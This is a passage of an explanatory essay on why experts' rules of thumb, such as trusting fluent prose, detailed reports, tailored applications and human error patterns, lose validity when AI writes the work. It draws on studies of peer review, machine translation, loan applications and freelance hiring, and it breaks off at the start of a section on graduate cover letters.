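# Expert rules of thumb that assume a human author, and why they fail on AI-generated work

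## What do experts' rules of thumb take for granted about the author?

Experts who judge other people's work rarely check all of it. A journal referee reads a manuscript without repeating the experiments, an engineer decides in a few minutes whether a bug report deserves an afternoon of investigation, and an examiner infers from a handful of answers how well a student understands a subject. They all rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb for judging something hard to observe from something easy to observe, called a cue. Experts treat fluent prose as a cue to competence and a long, detailed report as a cue to the work behind it.

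Experts learned these rules from work that people had made. Some of what they now read comes from large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from text and produce text or code on request. AI agents are LLMs that use software tools to take many actions in sequence. An agent can run an analysis and write it up, or probe a computer network for hours. Whether the rules still hold for such work depends on facts about human authors that people had little reason to write down when every author was human.

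### The lens model

The usual way to describe judgment from cues is the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik based on an analogy from his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the judge sees the quality at issue, called the criterion, only through cues, as if through a lens. Accuracy is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion. It depends on how strongly each cue is related to the criterion and how much weight the judge gives each cue.

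Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinicians in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47. Clinicians can make errors because they weigh the cues badly or inconsistently. But even clinicians who weigh them well can make errors, because inkblot responses are only loosely related to IQ. Brunswik thought this loose relationship was the more fundamental source of error.

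The two sides of the lens can change separately. A referee may give polish the same weight as always while the relation between polish and quality weakens, and nothing in the referee's own habits would show the change. A colleague couldn't directly observe how the referee uses polish, either. *Represented but misread* (2026) points out that researchers can only infer human judges' use of cues from their judgments.

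Cue validity is how well a cue predicts the hidden quality within a given population of authors. Researchers measure it in several ways. Users of the lens model take a correlation. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, compare pairs of objects, such as two cities of which one has a football team in the major league and the other has none. The rule is to guess that the city with the team is the larger, and then

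cue validity = correct inferences using the cue ÷ possible inferences using the cue.

On any of these measures, how valid a cue is depends on the population. Whether a city has a football team might be an excellent guide to its size in one country and useless in another. Gigerenzer and Brighton use the term ecological rationality for the study of the environments in which a heuristic succeeds or fails. In their simplest example, a fielder catches a ball by fixing his gaze on it and running at whatever speed keeps the angle of his gaze constant. He can ignore wind, spin and distance, but this method works only once the ball is high in the air.

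Experts' reliance on rules of thumb isn't simply laziness, because a rule of thumb can predict better than a method that uses more information. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that across 20 prediction problems, a heuristic that consulted cues in order of validity and stopped at the first one that separated the two options predicted better than multiple regression. The heuristic looked up 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for the regression. An experienced referee's shortcuts may therefore have been close to the best method available for the manuscripts on which the referee learned them.

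### What each kind of cue assumes about people

Fluency is the most familiar cue, and it rests on the fact that writing well takes skill. Good prose used to require a long education and editorial labour, which made polish a signal of competence, though an imperfect one, according to *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In *Ignore the Writing* (2026), the computer scientist Vassilis Kostakos argues, without citing data, that peer reviewers treated clear prose as a proxy for clear thought, and that this did no harm while writing well was difficult. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a rough draft also gave readers some idea of how much effort the research had received.

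A related group of cues shows effort. These include length, detail, and tailoring, which is how closely an application is fitted to the job post it answers. Experts can treat them as signs of effort because detail takes time. In *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026) give the example of a student who writes to a prospective advisor with specific remarks on the advisor's research. The remarks are informative, but the hours they took also give the advisor a reason to believe the student is interested. Economists since Michael Spence, whose signalling model deals with job markets, would call such an email a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because able or honest people can produce it more easily than others can. This difference matters more than the amount of effort involved. As Stafford notes in *When trusted signals collapse*, a signal stays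 reliable only if faking it is harder than sending it honestly. If careful and careless authors find it equally hard to write forty pages, length doesn't help a reader tell them apart, even if both worked hard.

Experts also use mistakes as cues. Human misunderstandings are few and patterned, so a teacher who has marked the same exercise for years knows where to look. People who solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones as well. Examiners depend on this when they take right answers to a few questions, which one line of research calls keystone questions, as proof that someone understands the whole concept. *Human Learning about AI* (2024), by the economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux, expresses the assumption as a model in which the chance of success rises with a person's ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. In this model, failure on an easy task is strong evidence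 of low ability, and success on a hard task is strong evidence of high ability. Standardised tests for people are based on models of this kind.

Defenders of computer networks watch for speed and persistence, and they take for granted that an intruder will tire. A human intruder has to read the screen, decide, type and eventually sleep, and may give up on a target that yields nothing for a week. A defence that only slows such a person down can therefore be good enough.

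A reader who could judge the work directly would not need these cues. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour distinguish practices that value a text for what it reveals about its producer from practices that value only the text. Someone who wants a readable summary of a meeting loses nothing if software wrote it well. The problem arises only when readers use the text to judge something else, such as whether an experiment took place, a software flaw exists, or an applicant can do the job.

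### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose human authors write 200 reports, of which 100 are sound, and that 80 of the sound reports and 20 of the unsound ones are polished (these figures are invented). Of the 100 polished reports, 80 are sound, so a reader who picks up a polished report can give it an 80% chance of being sound, compared with 50% before looking at the polish.

If software writes the reports instead, and 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones are polished, the same calculation puts the chance that a polished report is sound at 95 / (95 + 90), or about 0.51. The AI-written reports in this example are no worse than the human ones, since half of each are sound, but polish barely helps the reader tell which ones are.

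| Who wrote the reports | Sound reports that are polished | Unsound reports that are polished | Probability that a polished report is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Software | 95% | 90% | 0.51 |
| Half people, half software, unlabelled | 87.5% | 55% | 0.61 |
| People with sound findings, software for the rest | 60% | 90% | 0.40 |

Polish also loses validity as a cue when reports are compared in random pairs, one sound and one unsound. With human authors, the two reports differ in polish in 68% of pairs, and the more polished one is the sound one in 94% of those. With AI-written reports, only 14% of pairs differ in polish, and the more polished report is the sound one in 68% of those. A rough AI-written report is still somewhat suspicious (its probability of being sound is 0.33), but so few reports are rough that the reader can seldom use this.

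Most experts probably face the situation in the row for the unlabelled mixture. It hurts honest human authors too. Their polished reports should get 0.80, but a reader who cannot tell who wrote what can give them only 0.61. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour also observe, without numbers, that the mere availability of AI can weaken a text as evidence, even when its author wrote it unaided.

A cue can also reverse. In the last row, people who have found something real write their own reports in a hurry, and 60% of those reports are polished. People who have found nothing use a language model, and 90% of their reports are polished. A polished report then has a 0.40 probability of being sound, down from the starting 0.50, so an expert who still favours polish would do worse than choosing at random.

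Such reversals also happen in real cases. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Researchers found that a few of the signs the nurses were responding to were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Anyone who relied on the adult signs would have misread those infants.

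### How a cue stops working

Polish and detail stop being useful signs of an author's ability when everyone can produce them easily. A fluent page used to be informative because it took an incompetent author more effort than an able one, but language models reduce that effort to almost nothing for both. This is the change from 0.80 to 0.51 in the example. Easy polish can also do harm by changing what authors choose to work on. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) mathematically models a journal whose reviewers are moderately swayed by good writing. While polish takes a lot of effort, authors cannot easily use it to sway the reviewers, and the journal does more good than harm. Once the effort falls below a certain threshold, the same journal with the same reviewers becomes harmful, because it rewards every author for working on polish instead of substance.

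That result depends on the model's parameters. For some values, the threshold lies outside the possible range, and the journal stays beneficial however easy polish becomes. And if polish becomes so easy that it no longer takes effort away from substance, the only remaining harm is waste. Prose produced at the push of a button might therefore damage authors' incentives less than prose that is only somewhat easier to produce than before, but readers still could not tell the reports apart.

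Inferences from mistakes fail in a different way, when a model has some abilities but lacks others that usually accompany them in people. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and measured how hard each problem was by the share of people who got it wrong. The model answered 82% correctly and the average person 67%. But the model's success on a problem had no correlation with how hard people found it, and it did worse than people on the problems they found easy. An examiner who saw it fail one of those would have wrongly concluded that it would fail most of the test.

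People can also trust a model too much. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees it handle the harder subject will naturally trust it with the easier one. The researchers collected nearly 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a short interaction had left people overconfident.

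How independently an AI model's abilities vary is open to dispute. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares the scores of AI models on standard benchmarks and finds that every correlation is positive, so models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others. For 19 models and five benchmarks, a single general factor accounted for 90% of the variance, which resembles the pattern found in human intelligence tests. This is compatible with the findings on school mathematics, because better models can be better at everything on average while each still fails particular questions that no person would expect it to fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, calls such capabilities "jagged" because the systems excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. Newer models have fewer gaps, but an examiner needs to know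 where the remaining ones are, and how difficult a task is for people may be a poor guide to that.

The same caution applies to formal tests. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, stress that test designers select and calibrate questions on a defined human population, and that the tests may not be valid outside it. A heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may well return a number, they suggest, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

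Finally, a rule of thumb can fail because it relies on a human limit that no longer applies. Defenders who expect an intruder to pause or lose patience are relying on limits that even the most skilled person has. An AI agent doesn't need sleep, and several copies can work at once. Other rules rely on limits to how much a person can write. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on its net-neutrality rules and received millions of automated ones. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour use the case to show that a comment had been evidence that some citizen cared enough to write it. Simple scripts, without language models, were enough to break that inference. Kostakos expects the same to happen with manuscripts, since one author can now generate more plausible-looking ones in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle.

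### Why experts may not notice

Experts cannot easily revise an assumption that nobody has stated. The neonatal nurses could not at first explain how they recognised a sick infant, and researchers had to take them through specific cases to recover the cues. Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's account, in which a cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and the answer comes to mind without the expert necessarily being aware of the cue. A referee who finds a manuscript "careful" may not know how much of that impression came from the prose. Even a referee who did know would have had little reason to add the condition that a person wrote it.

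Institutions have the same difficulty. A thesis or a judge's written opinion has always served several purposes at once, and Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour argue that people could share the practice without agreeing on which purpose justified it. They cite a similar remark by the mathematician Terence Tao that the various goals of mathematics used to advance together, so mathematicians could pursue one or two as stand-ins for the rest, which they left largely implicit.

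Experts will probably notice quickly when a failing cue wastes their time, but slowly or never when it lets errors through. Larrick and Feiler emphasise in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience teaches only when it brings immediate and accurate feedback, and experts get such feedback for only some of their errors. An engineer who spends an afternoon on a bogus report knows by evening that it was bogus. A referee who passes an unsound paper will usually hear nothing, or will hear years later that someone failed to replicate it.

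Some feedback misleads people about how good their judgment is. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true. A reviewer who recommends a polished paper and then sees it accepted may similarly take the acceptance as confirmation of good judgment, even though the recommendation helped bring it about.

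A feeling of certainty does not help either. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. He still felt sure after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity.

Faster feedback might not be enough either. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants decide 60 times whether to delegate a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI system, and told them after each decision whether their pick had succeeded. The best policy was to use the AI only for the problems that people found hard. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chat partner, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem. When the same system appeared as a "black box" with no human features, 15% did.

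## Does fluent writing still point to a competent author?

People tend to believe text that is easy to read, whoever wrote it. This tendency is much older than language models, and it doesn't depend on whether polish is evidence of an author's competence. AI can make polished text so easy to produce that polish is no longer such evidence, but readers may still find it convincing.

### Ease of reading and judgments of truth

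Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take in information. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people true and false statements on a white background, some in black and some in yellow. People judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and the yellow ones at chance level. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* reviews another experiment, in which people judged rhyming aphorisms more accurate than ones that didn't rhyme.

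Easy reading can make people less careful, but it can also help them spot false information. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* gives evidence of both. When researchers asked how many animals Moses took on the ark, people who read the question in a difficult font were more likely to notice that it should have named Noah. But people who saw a clear infographic with health news were better at spotting false stories, possibly because easier reading left them more attention for the content.

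Zhang and colleagues tested material closer to a scientific manuscript than ink colour or rhyme. They had 81 people read short academic summaries, some true and some fabricated. The fabrications included an invented "Hua Dynasty" and matched the true summaries in length and tone. Without any label or other aid, readers rated the fabrications 6.28 out of 10 for truthfulness on average and the true summaries 5.78, a difference that chance could easily produce. One reader explained that the texts "sound believable and well written".

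Every summary was fluent, however, so the experiment could not measure how much fluency itself raised the ratings. The topics differed too, since readers without an aid saw true text only about quantum computing and fabricated text only about silk and matcha. Zhang and colleagues also excluded anyone with expert knowledge of the topics, who would presumably have questioned the mention of the Hua Dynasty.

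### Machine translation as a precedent

Translation researchers met this problem years before ChatGPT. They rate a translation's fluency (how well it reads) separately from its adequacy (how much of the meaning it keeps). In older systems the two scores rose and fell together, so a clumsy sentence was a useful warning that meaning had been lost. Neural translation systems were more fluent, but when they had too little suitable training data, they could produce smooth sentences unrelated to the original. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated "good morning" as "attack them".

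In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) tested how such errors affect trust. Their 89 participants each read five machine translations of news passages and saw a human translation after each one. The fourth machine translation was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but wrong for the rest. Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation but barely changed after the fluent but wrong one, even though readers had just seen the correct version. This was a small pilot with one example of each error, and Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether readers had understood the correct version, so some may not have noticed the error.

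In a larger experiment, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (*Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, 2025) gave 452 visitors to a language museum Spanish messages with English translations, and asked which of two photographs each message described. One message said the writer had stepped on letters and signs, which matched a photograph of a decorated floor. The translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested the other photograph, of a wall of sticky notes. Visitors who knew some Spanish noticed awkward English but missed errors of meaning. Only the 36 highly proficient visitors noticed both.

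Visitors who spoke no Spanish missed even the awkward English, which other English speakers had caught in an earlier check. They often relied on a translation because they couldn't assess it, even if they didn't assume it was correct, so fluency is only part of the explanation.

Readers can also look past fluency when they are able to check the content. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people original texts beside translations. Some were LLM translations that favoured easy reading, and others were versions the researchers had revised to stay closer to the original. Participants rated the closer versions higher when the texts were simple stories, but showed no reliable preference when they were difficult literary and philosophical prose. A referee who knows a manuscript's subject well can probably look past fluency, as the readers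 of the simple stories did, but a referee from a neighbouring field may not be able to.

Current systems still make errors of this kind. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists check 310 radiology reports that the commercial system DeepL had translated from German into English. Of the radiologists' ratings, 65.2% were good or excellent. But they also found a term for increased hardening of tissue translated as "multiple sclerosis", and a joint between the bones of a toe or finger translated as one at the base of a toe. The radiologists agreed closely on which words to correct but hardly at all on overall scores, so their general impressions of a translation were much less dependable than their line-by-line corrections.

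Error rates can also differ greatly between languages. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* reports clinically important errors in 7% of the sections translated into Spanish, both for AI and for professional translators. In Somali, the figures were 92% for AI and 13% for professionals. These error rates do not show whether the Somali text read smoothly or gave readers some warning of the errors.

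### Scientific manuscripts after ChatGPT

A translation can be checked against its original, but a referee reading a new manuscript usually has nothing comparable. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined what happened to writing as a cue in 2.1 million preprints, which are manuscripts posted online, often before peer review. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). They date from January 2018 to June 2024, which includes about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release.

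The researchers had to infer which authors had used an LLM. They took abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. For each later abstract they estimated α, the share of sentences that an LLM had modified, by finding the value that best fitted the formula

P(sentence) = (1 − α) × P(sentence | human word frequencies) + α × P(sentence | GPT-3.5 word frequencies).

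They classed a preprint as LLM-assisted if α was above 0.1. To score the writing, they reversed the sign of a standard readability formula, the Flesch Reading Ease score:

writing complexity = 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) + 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words) − 206.835.

Long words raise the score most. An extra syllable in every fifth word adds about 17 points, while five extra words in the average sentence add about 5. A high score means the text is harder to read, so the score measures nearly the opposite of processing fluency. It measures scholarly-sounding vocabulary, which a referee might take as a sign that the author knows the subject.

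The researchers measured quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among preprints with no detected LLM use, more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in all three repositories, but among LLM-assisted preprints it was associated with a lower chance. The association reversed in the same way for promotional words but only weakly for sentence length, so vocabulary accounts for most of the result.

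The effects are small, however. The table gives the approximate change in the odds of publication when a manuscript scores 20 points higher on complexity, calculated from the rounded coefficients that Kusumegi and colleagues published. The "adjusted" columns account for month of posting and field.

| Repository | No LLM use detected | LLM-assisted | No LLM use detected, adjusted | LLM-assisted, adjusted |
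|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +8% | −16% | +4% | −4% |
| bioRxiv | +4% | −8% | +4% | −4% |
| SSRN | +17% | −10% | +13% | −6% |

On arXiv, most of the raw reversal disappears after adjustment. The two groups still differ by more than chance would explain in every repository, but this does not show that the adjusted effect for LLM-assisted manuscripts is below zero. Vocabulary also revealed surprisingly little about human-written manuscripts, so a referee who relied heavily on it was already making a mistake before ChatGPT existed.

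Publication is an awkward measure of quality because referees read the prose before they decide. If they rejected more papers because the abstracts sounded like ChatGPT, the same reversal would appear even if the research were equally good. Kusumegi and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28,000 referee reports on 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, and found the same pattern in the referees' scores. Using scores helps with preprints that were still awaiting a decision in June 2024, but the ICLR referees had also read the prose, so their scores could have the same bias.

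Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions", but their data don't quite show this. Referees gave those papers lower marks, so on average the prose did not hide the weakness from them. The reversal is evidence that impressive vocabulary no longer predicts a favourable judgment. Publication records cannot show how often such language leads referees to accept bad work, because a paper that fooled them would have been published and counted as good.

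The detector almost certainly misses authors who revise an LLM's text heavily, and it was applied only to abstracts. The LLM-assisted group therefore consists of people whose abstracts still sounded like GPT-3.5, who may be less careful than other LLM users. Within that group, a high complexity score might only show how much of the writing the author left to the model. Adopters may also differ from other authors in ways that month and field do not capture, such as experience or first language, and Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that authors selected themselves into the group.

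The LLMs in the study are also old now. The reversal may depend on vocabulary that newer models no longer use, or that authors have learned to remove. The loss of information seems more likely to last, because it requires only that weak and strong authors can both get good prose.

### Loan applications

Repayment is a better test of quality than publication, because a borrower's prose cannot influence it once the loan is made. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) uses 231,144 loan requests from April 2007 to October 2008 on Prosper, an American website where individuals lent to one another. Lenders saw each borrower's credit grade, debts, missed payments and employment, and a free-text description of up to 4,000 characters. They funded 8.4% of the requests, and 35.3% of the funded borrowers defaulted.

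These figures and the link between writing and funding are observed. Funded requests tended to be longer and more formal, with fewer errors. Among borrowers with poor credit grades, though, less formal writing went with better funding outcomes.

Cong and colleagues then had ChatGPT rewrite the descriptions, asking it to make the borrower sound trustworthy. The rewrites were 18% longer on average and had 64% fewer language errors per word. In an experiment with 120 of the descriptions, the borrowers and their finances were the same in both versions. People who did not know which versions were rewritten scored the rewrites about 2.3 points higher for writing quality on a ten-point scale, and were about 1.5 points more willing to lend.

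The results from here on are simulated, since borrowers in 2007 didn't have ChatGPT and no lender decided on the rewritten applications. Cong and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict repayment from the financial data and the text, and used it to make the lending decisions. They also trained a version to imitate the 2007–08 lenders' decisions. The table shows the rate of false positives, which are loans that the model approves but the borrower fails to repay.

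| Simulated lender | Original text | ChatGPT text, lender judges as before | ChatGPT text, lender retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts repayment | 6.78% | 15.09% | 12.19% |
| Imitates past lenders | 16.19% | 19.75% | 24.37% |

The main result is the rise of 8.31 percentage points in the first row, from 6.78% to 15.09%. Retraining on ChatGPT-written applications reverses 2.90 of those points, or about a third, partly because the model gives more weight to financial data. One benefit is that the simulated lender rejects fewer people who would have repaid. That rate falls from 21.68% to 18.94%, then rises to 19.87% after retraining. But lenders lose more on a default than on a good loan they miss, and the simulated return on investment falls from 23.9% to 14.5%, then recovers to 20.6% after retraining.

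The second row is less reassuring. Cong and colleagues' figures for the pure imitator show false positives rising again after retraining and returns falling from 5.2% to 2.1%. Yet the researchers write that adjustment more or less restores the earlier efficiency when lenders lack powerful tools. Adjustment seems to help lenders who learn from repayments, but little here suggests that it helps those who go on copying old habits.

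The size of these effects depends on the set-up. Every borrower uses the same LLM with similar instructions, which makes the descriptions more alike than they might be in practice. Repayment is known only for the loans that lenders funded, so the model needs a statistical correction for the rest. The original descriptions raised the accuracy of its predictions only slightly, from 74.1% to 75.0% on a standard measure where guessing scores 50%. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than the exact 8.31 points. Employers who read cover letters face a similar problem, and the evidence on them comes from a real market.

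### The old cue was unfair

Fluent writing depended on an author's competence, but also on whether they had grown up with English or could afford an editor. Most high-impact research appears in English, which has given native speakers a substantial advantage, as Kusumegi and colleagues point out. Capable scientists who wrote awkward English lost credit for a reason unrelated to their science.

Rejecting manuscripts for rough prose is unfair to second-language authors, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half the manuscripts by native speakers and half those by second-language authors are sound. Native speakers polish 80% of their sound manuscripts and 20% of their unsound ones, while second-language authors polish 40% and 10%. A polished manuscript then has an 80% chance of being sound in either group, so a referee who looks only at polished work will see no bias. But a rough manuscript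 has a 20% chance of being sound if a native speaker wrote it and a 40% chance if a second-language author did. A referee who rejects all rough manuscripts loses 20% of the sound work by native speakers and 60% of the sound work by second-language authors.

LLMs can remove much of this penalty. Kusumegi and colleagues compared how many preprints researchers posted before and after they first showed signs of LLM use, relative to researchers who showed none. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89.3% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 40.0% for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, and more preprints need not mean better science. Still, one would expect a larger increase in the first group if writing in English had been holding capable people back.

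The gain in fairness and the loss of information have the same cause. Software that helps a good biologist in Osaka write like a native English speaker also helps someone with nothing to report. A referee who goes back to favouring polished writing would now reward both, and one who starts to distrust it could again penalise non-native speakers, this time for their polish. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which AI detectors often mistook non-native speakers' writing for machine output because its wording was more predictable. Editors may also fall back on an author's reputation and institution, which would hurt many of the same people.

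## Do tailoring and visible effort still separate strong applicants from weak ones?

An applicant can send the same well-written letter to fifty employers, so polish was never much evidence that someone wanted a particular job. Tailoring was better evidence because it took fresh work for each job, but language models can now write a tailored letter in seconds.

### Why effort can be evidence

People often treat effort as a sign of quality even when they can examine the product itself, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. Big Think describes a 2004 experiment in which Kruger and colleagues gave all participants the same poem but told half of them that it had taken only four hours to write. Participants who believed that more work had gone into the poem thought better of it. But Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that what participants inferred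 from effort depended on whether they had been led to think that good art takes effort or that it takes talent.

Employers have a better reason to care about effort, because they want to predict how a person will work. Spence's 1973 signalling model explains when effort helps them do so. Suppose that a tailored letter takes an able worker 2 units of effort and a weaker worker 5, and that the job is worth 4 units to either of them. If employers hire only people who send such letters, the able worker gains 4 − 2 = 2 by writing one, and the weaker worker would lose 5 − 4 = 1. Only able workers then write tailored letters, so employers can use the letters to identify them even if the content is useless.

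If the cost falls to 0.1 for both, each would gain 3.9 by writing a letter, so everyone writes one. An employer who receives a letter then learns nothing about its author. Employers can't hire everyone, so a letter no longer guarantees a job, but at a cost of 0.1 it is worth writing even if it raises the chance of being hired by only 3 percentage points.

The signal works only while the job is worth more than a letter costs the able worker and less than it costs the weaker one. If software cut both costs by 98%, to 0.04 and 0.10, the weaker worker's cost would still be two and a half times the able worker's, but everyone would write because the job would be worth more than either cost. One advantage is that able workers would no longer have to spend 2 on proving themselves.

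### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this kind of signalling on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers reply with a price, called a bid, and a short written proposal. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, which makes it hard to tell which applicants are good.

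The data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In April 2023 the website added its own AI tool, which used the job post and the worker's profile to write a proposal at the click of a button. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring by having Llama 4 Maverick, an LLM made by Meta, give each proposal 0, 1 or 2 points on nine criteria. Five were specific to the job, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood its goal. The other four were general, such as relevant experience and clear English. The job-specific points counted double:

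tailoring = (18 ÷ 28) × (2 × job-specific points + general points).

Scores ran from 0 to 18. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got zero job-specific points. In a small check, the LLM's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

The study measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged only about a minute and a half, so employers were relying on a signal that took very little work to send.

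| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the website's AI tool) |
| Cut in the bid that attracts employers as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completed job for each extra point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | none |
| Change in that chance when the worker spends twice as long on the application | +3.5 percentage points | +3.2 percentage points |

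The second row shows how much employers valued tailoring. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another was as attractive as a bid about $26 lower, when the average winning bid was $113. Galdin and Silbert could not detect any willingness to pay for the criteria that were not job-specific, which included good English.

By 2024 the $26 had fallen to $15. The proposals' scores were more spread out than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they had less reason to care.

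The third row shows that tailoring used to predict whether a hired worker would finish the job and earn five stars, but no longer did in the later period. The later figure rests on only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to make an effect even a third as large as the old one unlikely. Galdin and Silbert could observe results only for people who got the job, which probably makes tailoring look less useful than it was in both periods. Taken at face value, the two rows suggest that employers in 2024 were still paying something for tailoring even though it no longer predicted how well a hire would turn out.

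Time spent on the application, by contrast, predicted success about as well as before. But employers cannot see that time, and they can no longer infer it from tailoring. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that took twice as long scored about 0.6 points higher for tailoring. Among proposals written with the website's AI tool, one that took twice as long scored about 0.7 points lower. The link was weaker but still negative when Galdin and Silbert compared proposals by the same worker.

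Galdin and Silbert's main result is that, without written proposals, employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This result comes from a simulation, and nobody has observed it in the real market. Galdin and Silbert fitted a version of Spence's model to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals, so that simulated employers saw only bids and facts such as a worker's country and reputation. They also inferred ability from how workers bid and how much time they spent, rather than testing it, on the assumption that applying well is easier for abler people.

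Able workers lose so much in the simulation because they also tend to charge more. When employers can't recognise ability, they rely more on price, and the cheapest workers are, on average, slightly less able. Reputation and country help little, since they account for only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability. Employers' overall benefit hardly changes, because lower wages roughly make up for weaker workers. Workers' overall benefit falls by about 4%, even counting the time they save on proposals. Employers in the real market still gave tailoring some weight in 2024, so it had not gone as far as the simulated one.

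### How employers reacted, and what editing adds

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website around the launch of its AI tool, using about 5.5 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by comparing the words in the letter with those in the job post, rather than relying on an LLM's opinion. The score gives rare words more weight and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same words in the same proportions.

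Before the tool launched, applicants with more tailored letters were more likely to get a callback, meaning the employer started a private chat. After the launch, tailoring's correlation with callbacks was 51% weaker, and its correlation with job offers was 79% weaker. Workers used the tool for only 17% of letters, but employers couldn't tell which ones, so they had reason to discount every tailored letter. Some workers presumably also used ChatGPT outside the website, where the researchers couldn't see it.

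Individual workers still had good reason to use the tool. Cui and colleagues estimate that it raised a user's chance of a callback by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 7%. The estimate is imprecise, and the benefit faded after two months. Workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored improved the most.

Employers relied slightly more on past reviews instead. An applicant's rank by past reviews became about 5% more predictive of callbacks but no more predictive of offers. The website also lists applicants in that order, so employers who simply stopped reading letters and started at the top would have produced the same result. The share of jobs that employers filled did not change, but the people they hired may have been less suitable.

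Cui and colleagues also measured how long workers spent on an AI draft before sending it. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the drafts within a minute. When a worker spent 3.5 minutes longer than they usually did, the chance of an offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, about half the 0.6% average for AI-assisted applications.

This seems to conflict with Galdin and Silbert's finding that AI-written proposals tend to score lower on tailoring when workers spend more time on them. But this result is about getting hired, and both can be true if editing improves something that the tailoring score misses. An AI draft already repeats much of the job post. A worker who cuts some of the repetition and mentions a similar website they built last year might lower the score and still make the proposal more convincing. This is a guess, because neither team's time data show what workers changed.

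Alternatively, the edits may have had no effect. People may spend longer on applications for jobs they want and are suited to, and employers may hire them because they are suited. Comparing applications by the same worker controls for how careful that worker is, but not for differences between jobs. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the link may not be causal. Time spent still predicts a five-star result, which is consistent with either explanation.

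### Cover letters for graduate jobs

Proposals on Freelancer.com average around a hundred words, and employers there usually want a single task done. A cover letter for a permanent job is longer and includes more about the applicant. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports two experiments with such letters.

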